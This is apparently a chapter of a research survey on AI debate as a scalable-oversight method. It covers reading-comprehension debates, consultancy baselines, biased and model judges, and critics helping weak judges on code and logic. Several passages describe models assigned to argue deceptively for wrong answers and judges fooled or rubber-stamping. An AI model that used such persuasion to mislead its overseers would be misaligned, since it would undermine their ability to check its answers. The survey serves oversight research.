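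## Hidden stories: arguments for two answers to a reading question

After Barnes and Christiano's work, researchers mostly set obfuscated arguments aside and studied the more basic question of whether a judge who reads an argument for each of two answers picks the right one more often. They usually tested this with a long story that the experts had read and the judge had not. The judge sees a question about the story, the right answer, a tempting wrong answer and an argument for each. In effect, the judge gets the best argument for each answer without having to ask for it.

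### A tempting wrong answer

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reading tests. Twenty-two hired writers read long texts, mostly science-fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s, and wrote questions about them with four possible answers each. Some people then answered the questions after reading the whole text, while others had 40 seconds to skim or search it and five more seconds to choose. About half of the 6,737 questions count as hard, meaning that most of the fast readers got them wrong. New readers with unlimited time, deciding by majority vote, got 89.1% of the hard questions right, so even a judge who read everything would make some mistakes.

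A choice between two answers keeps only one of the three wrong ones. The careful readers had also named the best "distractor" among the options they rejected, and most of the later experiments kept the one named most often, though the readers agreed only weakly. The wrong answer is therefore one that some careful readers found tempting, which makes it harder to reject than one picked at random.

### Ninety seconds with the story

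In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to argue for one answer or the other. One question was what showed the humility of Si, a space pilot. The right answer is that he didn't expect people at the Kudos Room, a fashionable bar, to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

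The argument for the right answer is that Si had dreamed of the bar while alone in his spacecraft, and was taken aback when a woman there recognised him. The argument for the wrong answer is that Si cared little for status symbols and would have preferred something more practical than a watch. Quotes from the story support this, and it makes Si sound modest, but it is about what he wanted rather than how he behaved at the banquet.

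Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with up to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk, who had 90 seconds per question. Unlike Ought's judges, they had the story on their screens, though it was too long to read in that time. Clicking on an excerpt took them to that place in the text.

Parrish and colleagues compared workers who saw only the story, workers who also saw the excerpts, and workers who saw the arguments as well. The table shows their accuracy by the criterion used to classify the wrong answer as tempting.

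| What the workers saw | Fast readers fell for the wrong answer | Careful readers named it the best distractor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and excerpts | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, excerpts and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The excerpts helped in every column, but adding the arguments removed part of the gain. Workers were also slightly swayed by length, choosing an answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in its argument. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments, some only after finding them too misleading.

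The two writers never answered each other, which might explain the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore had ten new writers attack the existing arguments. They also replaced the hurried workers with 16 judges, the better half of a group of 32, and gave them five minutes per judgment.

In one story, an alien ship has captured some passengers, and the question is what the ship mainly cares about. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, while the wrong one has them going unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The argument for the wrong answer is that people who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. The reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and it includes a quote in which the ship says its masters only want to question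 and examine the passengers.

Another writer also attacked the argument for the right answer, calling it deceptive because it left out the masters' bad intentions. A judge has to notice that this complaint, even if fair, gives no reason to believe in the bounty hunters.

Judges who saw only the story and excerpts chose correctly 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% of the time after reading the replies. Parrish and colleagues then changed the scoring so that judges scored better by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Under this scoring, judges gave a wrong answer between 13% and 14% of the time, with or without arguments. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

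### Debaters with practice

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the first clear success, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, when they hid the story completely from the judges and recruited people who were good at arguing. Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. The researchers chose hard questions that most careful readers thought needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quote would rarely settle the answer.

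A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The software highlighted these verified quotes, which came word for word from the story. After each round the judge could put questions to the debaters, and then chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate.

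For comparison, other judges questioned a single consultant, who had twice the space and argued for the right answer half the time. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). Debates also took fewer rounds on average (2.7, compared with four for consultancies) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, compared with 5.8%).

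Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1, but judges of human consultants averaged −1.24. A judge loses only 0.07 points for giving the right answer 95%, but 4.3 for giving the wrong answer 95%, so a few confident mistakes outweigh many successes. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, only 0.11 better than the judge who said 50%, even though they were 84% accurate.

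Michael and colleagues read through the failed consultancies and debates, about 25 of each. In 52% of those consultancies, the judge could not get the crucial evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of those debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence. They concluded that more skilled experts should make consultancy worse and debate better, although dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months after the debates and the group of participants had changed.

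When OpenAI's GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than people did and often repeated its own quotes. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

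### Selecting the more persuasive argument

Models soon became good enough for debate to help. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used several models from 2023, which are far behind those of 2026. Two copies of a model wrote at the same time for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and software marked each quote as verified or unverified. The human judges were 21 people whom the researchers selected for agreeing with other judges and explaining their choices well. These are the accuracies with GPT-4-Turbo as the expert:

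| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 48% suggests that GPT-4-Turbo did not simply remember these old stories. It got 92.5% right when it could read them, so debate closed about three fifths of the gap between these two scores.

Human judges seem to have made fairly different mistakes from one another, since combining six judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Voting helped much less in the calculation about Ought's album trials, because a misleading quote fooled most of its readers. But the test with people covered only 47 questions, and the debaters had no particular skill at finding quotes that would mislead most readers.

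Khan and colleagues also tested what happens when experts get better at persuading the judge. A model wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and a second model that hadn't read the story picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Neither step used the correct answers. In some cases another model also criticised a draft before the debater rewrote it. This produced 20 debaters of varying strength, which competed for Elo ratings like those of chess players. A debater with rating $E_1$ should beat one with rating $E_2$ with probability

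$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

The same debater did better when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. So the judge was right more often when two copies of a highly rated debater argued against each other. With consultants, by contrast, selecting the most persuasive arguments helped the dishonest ones more, and the judge's accuracy fell.

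Irving and colleagues hoped for this when they claimed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But much of the difference in ratings came from which model was debating, and a stronger model finds better evidence as well as more persuasive words. The models' makers had also trained them to be honest, and the models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. Selecting from finished arguments is also milder pressure than training a model to win.

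### Why the results differ

The researchers compared debate with different things, so their results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues gave their comparison group the quotes alone, to measure what the arguments added. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, and Khan and colleagues compared it with consultancy and with no help. Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotes, only arguments, or both. It did best with only quotes and worst with only arguments. This matches the result from Parrish and colleagues, whose judges also did better without the debaters' arguments.

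The time limit is a less convincing explanation. In a pilot study for the first experiment, judges with arguments did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds, and arguments still didn't help in the second experiment, where judges had five minutes. It probably mattered more that those judges could search the story themselves. They chose correctly about two times in three without help, so the experts had less to contribute.

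There is also little evidence that the chance to reply made the difference. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately after one or two rounds, and weaker model judges got worse as the debate continued. Human judges did no better when they could question the debaters than when they only read the transcript. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate with one turn and with two. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory that a debate works by following a disagreement down to a point the judge can check. However, the debaters in these experiments could write whatever they liked and were not required to narrow the dispute.

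Skill is the more plausible cause. Michael and colleagues' two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged. When Khan and colleagues used weaker debaters, their human judges' accuracy fell. People still misjudged some debates between the stronger debaters, and in two thirds of those the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly, often overlooking a passage that would have proved its case.

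### Fetching evidence and checking reasoning

An expert can help a judge by fetching evidence the judge lacks, or by helping to check reasoning the judge can already see. For the patient considering eye surgery, one expert might produce the twelve-year study, and another might explain why a study without a comparison group doesn't prove much. When the story is hidden from the judge, fetching evidence is so valuable that it alone could explain any gain. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization (2025)*, which still uses these stories, argues that hiding the text makes the result depend more on reasoning skill, but the success of quotes without arguments suggests otherwise.

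In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate both with and without hiding material from the judge. They used 128 two-answer questions from each of nine collections. For three collections, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. For the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters did. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and it also served as a judge alongside three weaker models.

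When the judges could not see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge did better still when it could read the article. This was true even of weak judges, for whom two stronger models had picked out parts of the text in the debate.

Debate did much less for the judges when nothing was hidden. These are the results for the five collections without images:

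| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The middle two rows matter most. Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma was too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no stronger than the judge. The middle rows show one small gain and one result that could be chance.

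They also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's reasoning. In Ought's film trial the second expert could see such a flaw but had no way to explain it. Here the judge often had the explanation and still picked the wrong answer.

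Debate could still help with checking despite these results. Kenton and colleagues instructed the models to debate but did not train them to do so, and they suspected that the judges' training had prepared them better for answering questions than for judging debates. Two later papers about judges who are not missing a text, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), report more encouraging results.

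Michael and colleagues' human consultants quoted more new text per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), but judges made more mistakes with consultants than with debaters. The amount of evidence therefore can't explain debate's advantage. Debate adds an opponent who can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. For a judge who can't see the text, asking for the best quote in favour of each answer may be more useful than asking for the best argument.

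### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Most of these successes are against consultancy, and the researchers made their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which people can't tell true answers from false ones and models learn to defend either. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating such a consultant shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time, which hardly anyone would dispute. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline.

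How weak it is depends on how often consultants would be wrong if they could choose. Let $h$ be the judge's accuracy with an honest consultant, $d$ the accuracy with a dishonest one, and $q$ the share of consultants who defend the right answer. The judge's overall accuracy is then

$$qh + (1-q)d.$$

Michael and colleagues' dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so the judge's accuracy with a dishonest consultant, $d$, is 60%. Overall accuracy was 74% with half the consultants honest ($q = 1/2$), so accuracy with an honest consultant, $h$, must be about 88%. If consultants defended the right answer 90% of the time, the same judges would be right about 85% of the time, slightly more often than in the debates. Debate gives higher accuracy in this comparison only if more than about one consultant in seven defends the wrong answer.

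Kenton and colleagues approximated this case by counting only the consultancies in which the model defended the answer it would have chosen on its own. With a hidden article, that answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate than in debates where one side had chosen its answer in the same way. But when the model's choice was wrong, judges accepted it far more often in consultancy than in debate. This risk matters outside experiments too because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, people who use an AI model often have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, much like the judge in a consultancy.

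Sudhir and colleagues take the point to its extreme with a judge who believes whatever the model chooses to say. On school mathematics problems, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would look excellent while supervising nothing. They propose measuring how much better an expert does by telling the truth:

$$\log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}.$$

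Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer after an expert has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after an expert has argued for that one. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The gullible judge gives both answers 100%, so the difference is zero.

On this view the half-and-half consultant is less arbitrary than it seems. Suppose an expert simply earns one point when the judge picks its answer. An honest consultant earns $h$ on average and a dishonest one $1-d$, so honesty is worth

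$$h - (1-d) = 2\cdot\frac{h+d}{2} - 1.$$

The fraction is the judge's accuracy when half the consultants argue for the wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, honest experts persuaded the judge more often than dishonest ones, by 48 percentage points in consultancy and 68 in debate. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to which method rewards honesty more, but it provides little evidence about which would give a user better answers. It also doesn't show whether debate does better because the experts compete or only because the judge hears from both sides.

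In double consultancy, the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared this with debate between models that had learned by debating copies of themselves, again on the hidden stories. Judges were still most accurate with debate. In a single-turn version, both methods gave the judge two arguments written without sight of each other. Judges were equally accurate with both before training, but by halfway through training they were more accurate with the models trained for debate, even though those models never got to answer an opponent.

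## Little-known science: judges who begin with a belief

Judges who had never seen the hidden story had no reason to favour either answer before the experts began to argue. Outside experiments, judges often do have such a reason. A patient whose sister is happy with her laser surgery will probably lean towards "yes" before any surgeon speaks, so the arguments for "no" must be stronger to persuade that patient.

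In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues studied judges who begin with a belief. They chose ten technologies and discoveries that many people know little about, such as quantum computers, mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. For each topic they wrote ten questions, each with a true and a false statement as the candidate answers.

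Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. About half chose the mistaken one. Participants then chose between two specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up because such flights were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will find the false statement more natural. Participants' specific choices matched their general belief about two thirds of the time.

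Next, the participants read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which each wrote three turns of at most 100 words. The debater for the true statement mentioned that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent argued that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". Each debater had to stick to its general statement, so the dishonest one could not admit that the aircraft existed and then quibble about the market. Participants could not look anything up. Finally, they chose between the specific statements again.

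### How people changed their minds

Of the 507 people in the experiments, 92 took part in this basic version. Before the debate, 38 of them (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did (57.6%, p = 0.028). Nineteen people switched from the false statement to the true one, and four switched the other way.

35% of the people who were wrong switched, compared with 11% of those who were right. The group would also have improved somewhat if people had guessed again, because it started below 50%, but then those who were right would have switched as often as those who were wrong.

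Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. They changed their minds more often than the people who read debates, but 18 switched from the true statement to the false one and 16 switched the other way. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debates.

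The people with a mistaken general belief gained most from debate, going from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the others went from 61.7% to 70.2%. The groups were so small that neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the mistaken group still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. No specialist checked the statements. The American ban came in 1973, three years before Concorde's first commercial flight, so even the "existing market" in the true statement is debatable.

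An earlier experiment makes the main result more believable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 whether particular claims were true or false. Debates between copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancies went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people with mainstream views started with the right verdict, they abandoned it in about 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. These judges assessed one claim at a time, but choosing between "true" and "false" is close to choosing between two answers.

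### A different question after the debate

Carro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debate corrects only the statement it is about or also the general belief behind it. They had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the debate about American policy, for example, the second question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Anyone now convinced that supersonic airliners existed should choose the commercial flight.

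These people got 50.6% of the original questions right before the debate and 58.4% of the new ones right after it. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 49% to 67%, so the improvement could be chance. The second figure is almost the same as the 57.6% in the basic version, which the researchers take as a sign that the benefit carries over. But the people in the basic version started nine points lower and gained twice as much, so the similar final scores are weak evidence of this.

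### Arguing against a leaning

A judge who asks for the best argument on each side has to combine the replies with what they already think. Let $R$ be how many times more likely the judge would be to hear these two arguments if the first answer were right than if the second were. As in the earlier calculation about weak arguments, the judge multiplies the starting odds on the first answer by $R$. A judge who starts 60% sure of the second answer changes sides if $R$ is above 1.5. One who starts 90% sure needs an $R$ above 9. The same two arguments can therefore change one judge's verdict but not the other's, even if both reason perfectly. Rahman and colleagues' debates fit this pattern. Judges who started with the wrong verdict corrected it 61.5% of the time if their confidence was below 40%, and 33.3% of the time if it was above 70%.

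Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, makes this worse because it distorts $R$ as well. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the second answer and hears two equally good arguments, each of which should triple the odds of the answer it supports. They cancel out, so the judge should stay at 80%. If the judge gives the unwelcome argument only half its proper weight, the odds go from 4 to 1 to

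$$4 \times \frac{3}{1.5} = 8 \text{ to } 1,$$

or 89%. A judge with the opposite leaning becomes surer of the opposite answer after reading the same text.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in people who know which answer a model gave. They gave each of 106 freelancers 48 two-answer questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. The research made them surer of GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that could earn $15 for each right answer. Confirmation bias could explain this, but so could a quick search turning up the same misleading material that caused GPT-4's errors.

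Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, such as what a particular Lojban word means. This is similar to a judge asking an expert "What subquestion should I ask next?" The questions did not help. Freelancers who received them got 73% right, and the others got 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Ten people who worked without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them did better than all 106 freelancers.

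Reading arguments for both answers may help people when the model is wrong. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people chose between two answers after chatting with a model, and half of them first read an argument for each answer. This half was right 73% of the time and the other half 69%, a difference that could be chance, and neither half did better than the model's own 75%. But on questions the model got wrong, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison. If the result holds up, a judge who is inclined to trust a model should ask it for the best argument against its own answer.

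### Model judges

Carro and colleagues (2026) also had eight AI models judge the debates about technology. The models judged once without an assigned belief, and again with a particular general belief assigned in their instructions. The table shows how often they chose the true statement before and after the debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned the mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
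| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

In the middle column, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss there is not quite significant (p = 0.068), but it did fall significantly after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

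The larger models probably knew most of these facts from their training, so arguments for the true side could add little to what they knew, while the false side gave them a fluent argument for the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, such as when experts can quote a text the judge can't see. This would also explain why people gained more.

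When assigned a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like the biased judge in the calculation above. After debates it moved slightly further towards whichever belief it had. After consultancies it moved away from it, falling from 92% to 75% when the belief was correct and rising from 11% to 21% when it was mistaken.

But the models had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its mistaken belief may simply have been following the first instruction. Models can even judge more accurately when they are assigned beliefs. When Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and Covid beliefs of their human judges, its accuracy after debates was 78.5%, compared with 69.8% without them and 70.1% for the human judges. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how a model would treat a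 belief it had picked up in training.

### Which argument comes first

The order of the arguments had a large effect that the averages in the table don't show. Without an assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Both models chose the first statement about 70% of the time. A developer who always put the true statement first would have concluded that debate helps Llama.

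Order also affects other judges' verdicts. Those tested in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses swapped places. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the result in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

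Speaking order may affect people too. In the detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues, participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

The second position is sometimes the better one. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. The judge, another model, favoured the second speaker in nearly every pairing.

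A judge who asks for the best argument on each side should therefore have the experts write their replies without seeing each other's, then compare the replies in both orders. If the judge is a model and its verdict changes with the order, the arguments have not settled the question. A human judge can't forget the first reading, so a second person would have to read the replies in the opposite order.

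### Voting and talking

Several judges can also cancel out one another's leanings. Carro and colleagues (2026) sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three whose members had read the same debate, and counted their votes. The majority was right in 31 groups (43.1%) before the debate and 45 (62.5%) after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these numbers to 33 (45.8%) and 47 (65.3%). The last was the best result for people in the study, though it beat ordinary voting by only two groups.

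The gain is about as large as one would expect if people made independent mistakes. Across these experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. By the calculation used for voting in Ought's album trials, a majority of three such judges would be right about 63% of the time.

Discussing the debates did not make people more accurate. In small groups with a neutral coordinator, 127 people talked for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

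Discussion did more harm among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave two copies the correct belief and the third the mistaken one, or the other way round. When the copies had to agree on an answer, the accuracy of panels with a correct majority fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. About 11% of these panels went from right to wrong, whereas only 2.5% of the panels with a mistaken majority went from wrong to right. Some of the difference may come from panels that failed to agree, since the researchers counted those as wrong.

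When the copies did not have to agree, minority judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the mistaken belief gave up the wrong answer 17.7%. This difference is not significant after correction for the number of tests. It reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so either kind of variety could be the cause.

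More judges are of little use if they make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on whether single answers were correct, and the best panel of three scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best judge alone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' errors, averaging over $K$ judges multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}.$$

For three independent judges this is one third. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.87, so the two extra judges add almost nothing.

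### Arguments for a side the model does not believe

The two replies to a best-argument question may also differ in quality because the expert believes only one of the answers. Carro and colleagues (2025) studied this with 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion. They counted an answer as a model's belief if the model kept giving it when they repeated and reworded the question. Four models then argued for and against their own beliefs.

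Debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the other side more. The researchers suggest that defending a position one doesn't hold may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people.

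A judge who picks the better-looking argument and accepts the answer it supports could therefore end up with the answer the expert itself would reject. The debate results are only partly reassuring, because the judge chose the same side of a dilemma about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. If the judge shared most of the debaters' beliefs, the debaters would have won more often when arguing for their own side, even without arguing any better.

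These questions have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the more polished arguments mislead judges. The trials with people are better evidence on this. Claude Opus 4.5 probably had the information that Concorde had flown, but it still had to write the best case it could that Concorde hadn't. If that made the false case more polished, people still moved towards the truth.

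## Code, logic and mathematics: weak model judges and trained critics

Most of the model judges in the science debates probably knew the facts already, so the debaters had little to add. A harder test is to give a weak judge problems it often can't solve even though nothing is hidden from it. Two studies from 2026 did this with programming, logic puzzles and mathematics, where the researchers could check every verdict against a known right answer. In both, the judge decided whether a single proposed answer was right, rather than choosing between two. It had help from a critic, a model that assesses or attacks an answer without having to offer its own.

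A judge can use the same help to choose between two answers by assessing each with a critic and picking the one it accepts. Suppose it accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, and flips a coin if it accepts both or neither. It then picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

So a critic who makes the judge reject more wrong answers, but no more right ones, also helps the judge choose between two answers. The formula gives only a rough estimate here, because the right answers in these studies came mostly from easier problems and the wrong ones from harder problems, whereas a judge choosing between two answers compares answers to the same problem.

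### Critics who may agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, a model called the proposer answers a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its answer without a critic. This is a stronger baseline than having consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, because the proposer always defends the answer it gave.

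The problems were 976 tasks from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1, because a judge who accepts nearly everything can have a high accuracy when most answers are right. If $h$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $m$ the number of right answers it rejects and $f$ the number of wrong answers it accepts, then the F1 score for right answers is

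$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+m+f}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding score for wrong answers. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that accepts all of them has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1, in points | How often the judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
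| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Of the five changes, only the gains in the top three rows are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row falls to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate.

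Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles. Its judge accepted about 22 of the 45 wrong answers after consultancy, but only about 10 after debate. It rejected one right answer after consultancy and none after debate. By the formula above, a judge with these error rates would choose correctly between a right and a wrong answer about 75% of the time with consultancy and 89% with debate.

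### What the judge needs from the critic

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that saw only the answer. Of the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than the judge, and the critic in the smaller Qwen pairing was only 0.7 points better. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that can't explain why only three succeeded.

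A further test supports this explanation. The researchers kept the debates from the first row of the table but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The gain from debates shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the new judge did better than the old one without debates but no better with them.

The judge must also check what the critic says. One programming task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. That total must be at least $2n-1$, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out for itself, tried a three-node example that neither model had used, and rejected the program.

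The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. For the input 0, the program printed 4 instead of the correct 1. The critic named this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table of tests in which it gave the program a special rule for 0 that did not exist, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Critics also sometimes invent errors in correct answers. On one logic puzzle, the critic worked out the right grid, which matched the proposer's in the disputed row, but then claimed that the proposer's grid had a 7 where it had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the claim. Such objections were rare in the logic puzzles, at 0.8% to 1.7% of all debates, and more common in programming, at 3.0% to 10.7%. Critics more often made the opposite mistake of approving wrong answers.

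Both conditions held in the successful pairings and both failed in the others, so it is hard to tell from only five pairings which matters more. The figures for how often judges did their own checking are also less reassuring than they look, because they cover only correct verdicts and an AI model classified them without a human check. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, fell from 87.5% when the critic was right to 46.6% when it was wrong. Some drop is to be expected because critics are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues concede that the judge was probably often "just rubber stamping".

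That may be good enough if the critic is honest and knows more than the judge. It would be a serious weakness if the critic earned a reward for misleading the judge, but no critic in this experiment did.

### One critique or a whole debate

The judges did about as well when they read only the answer and the critic's opening assessment as when they read the full debate. In the three successful pairings, the two versions led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. With the Gemini models, the short version cost about 13 cents per puzzle, compared with 49 cents for the full debate.

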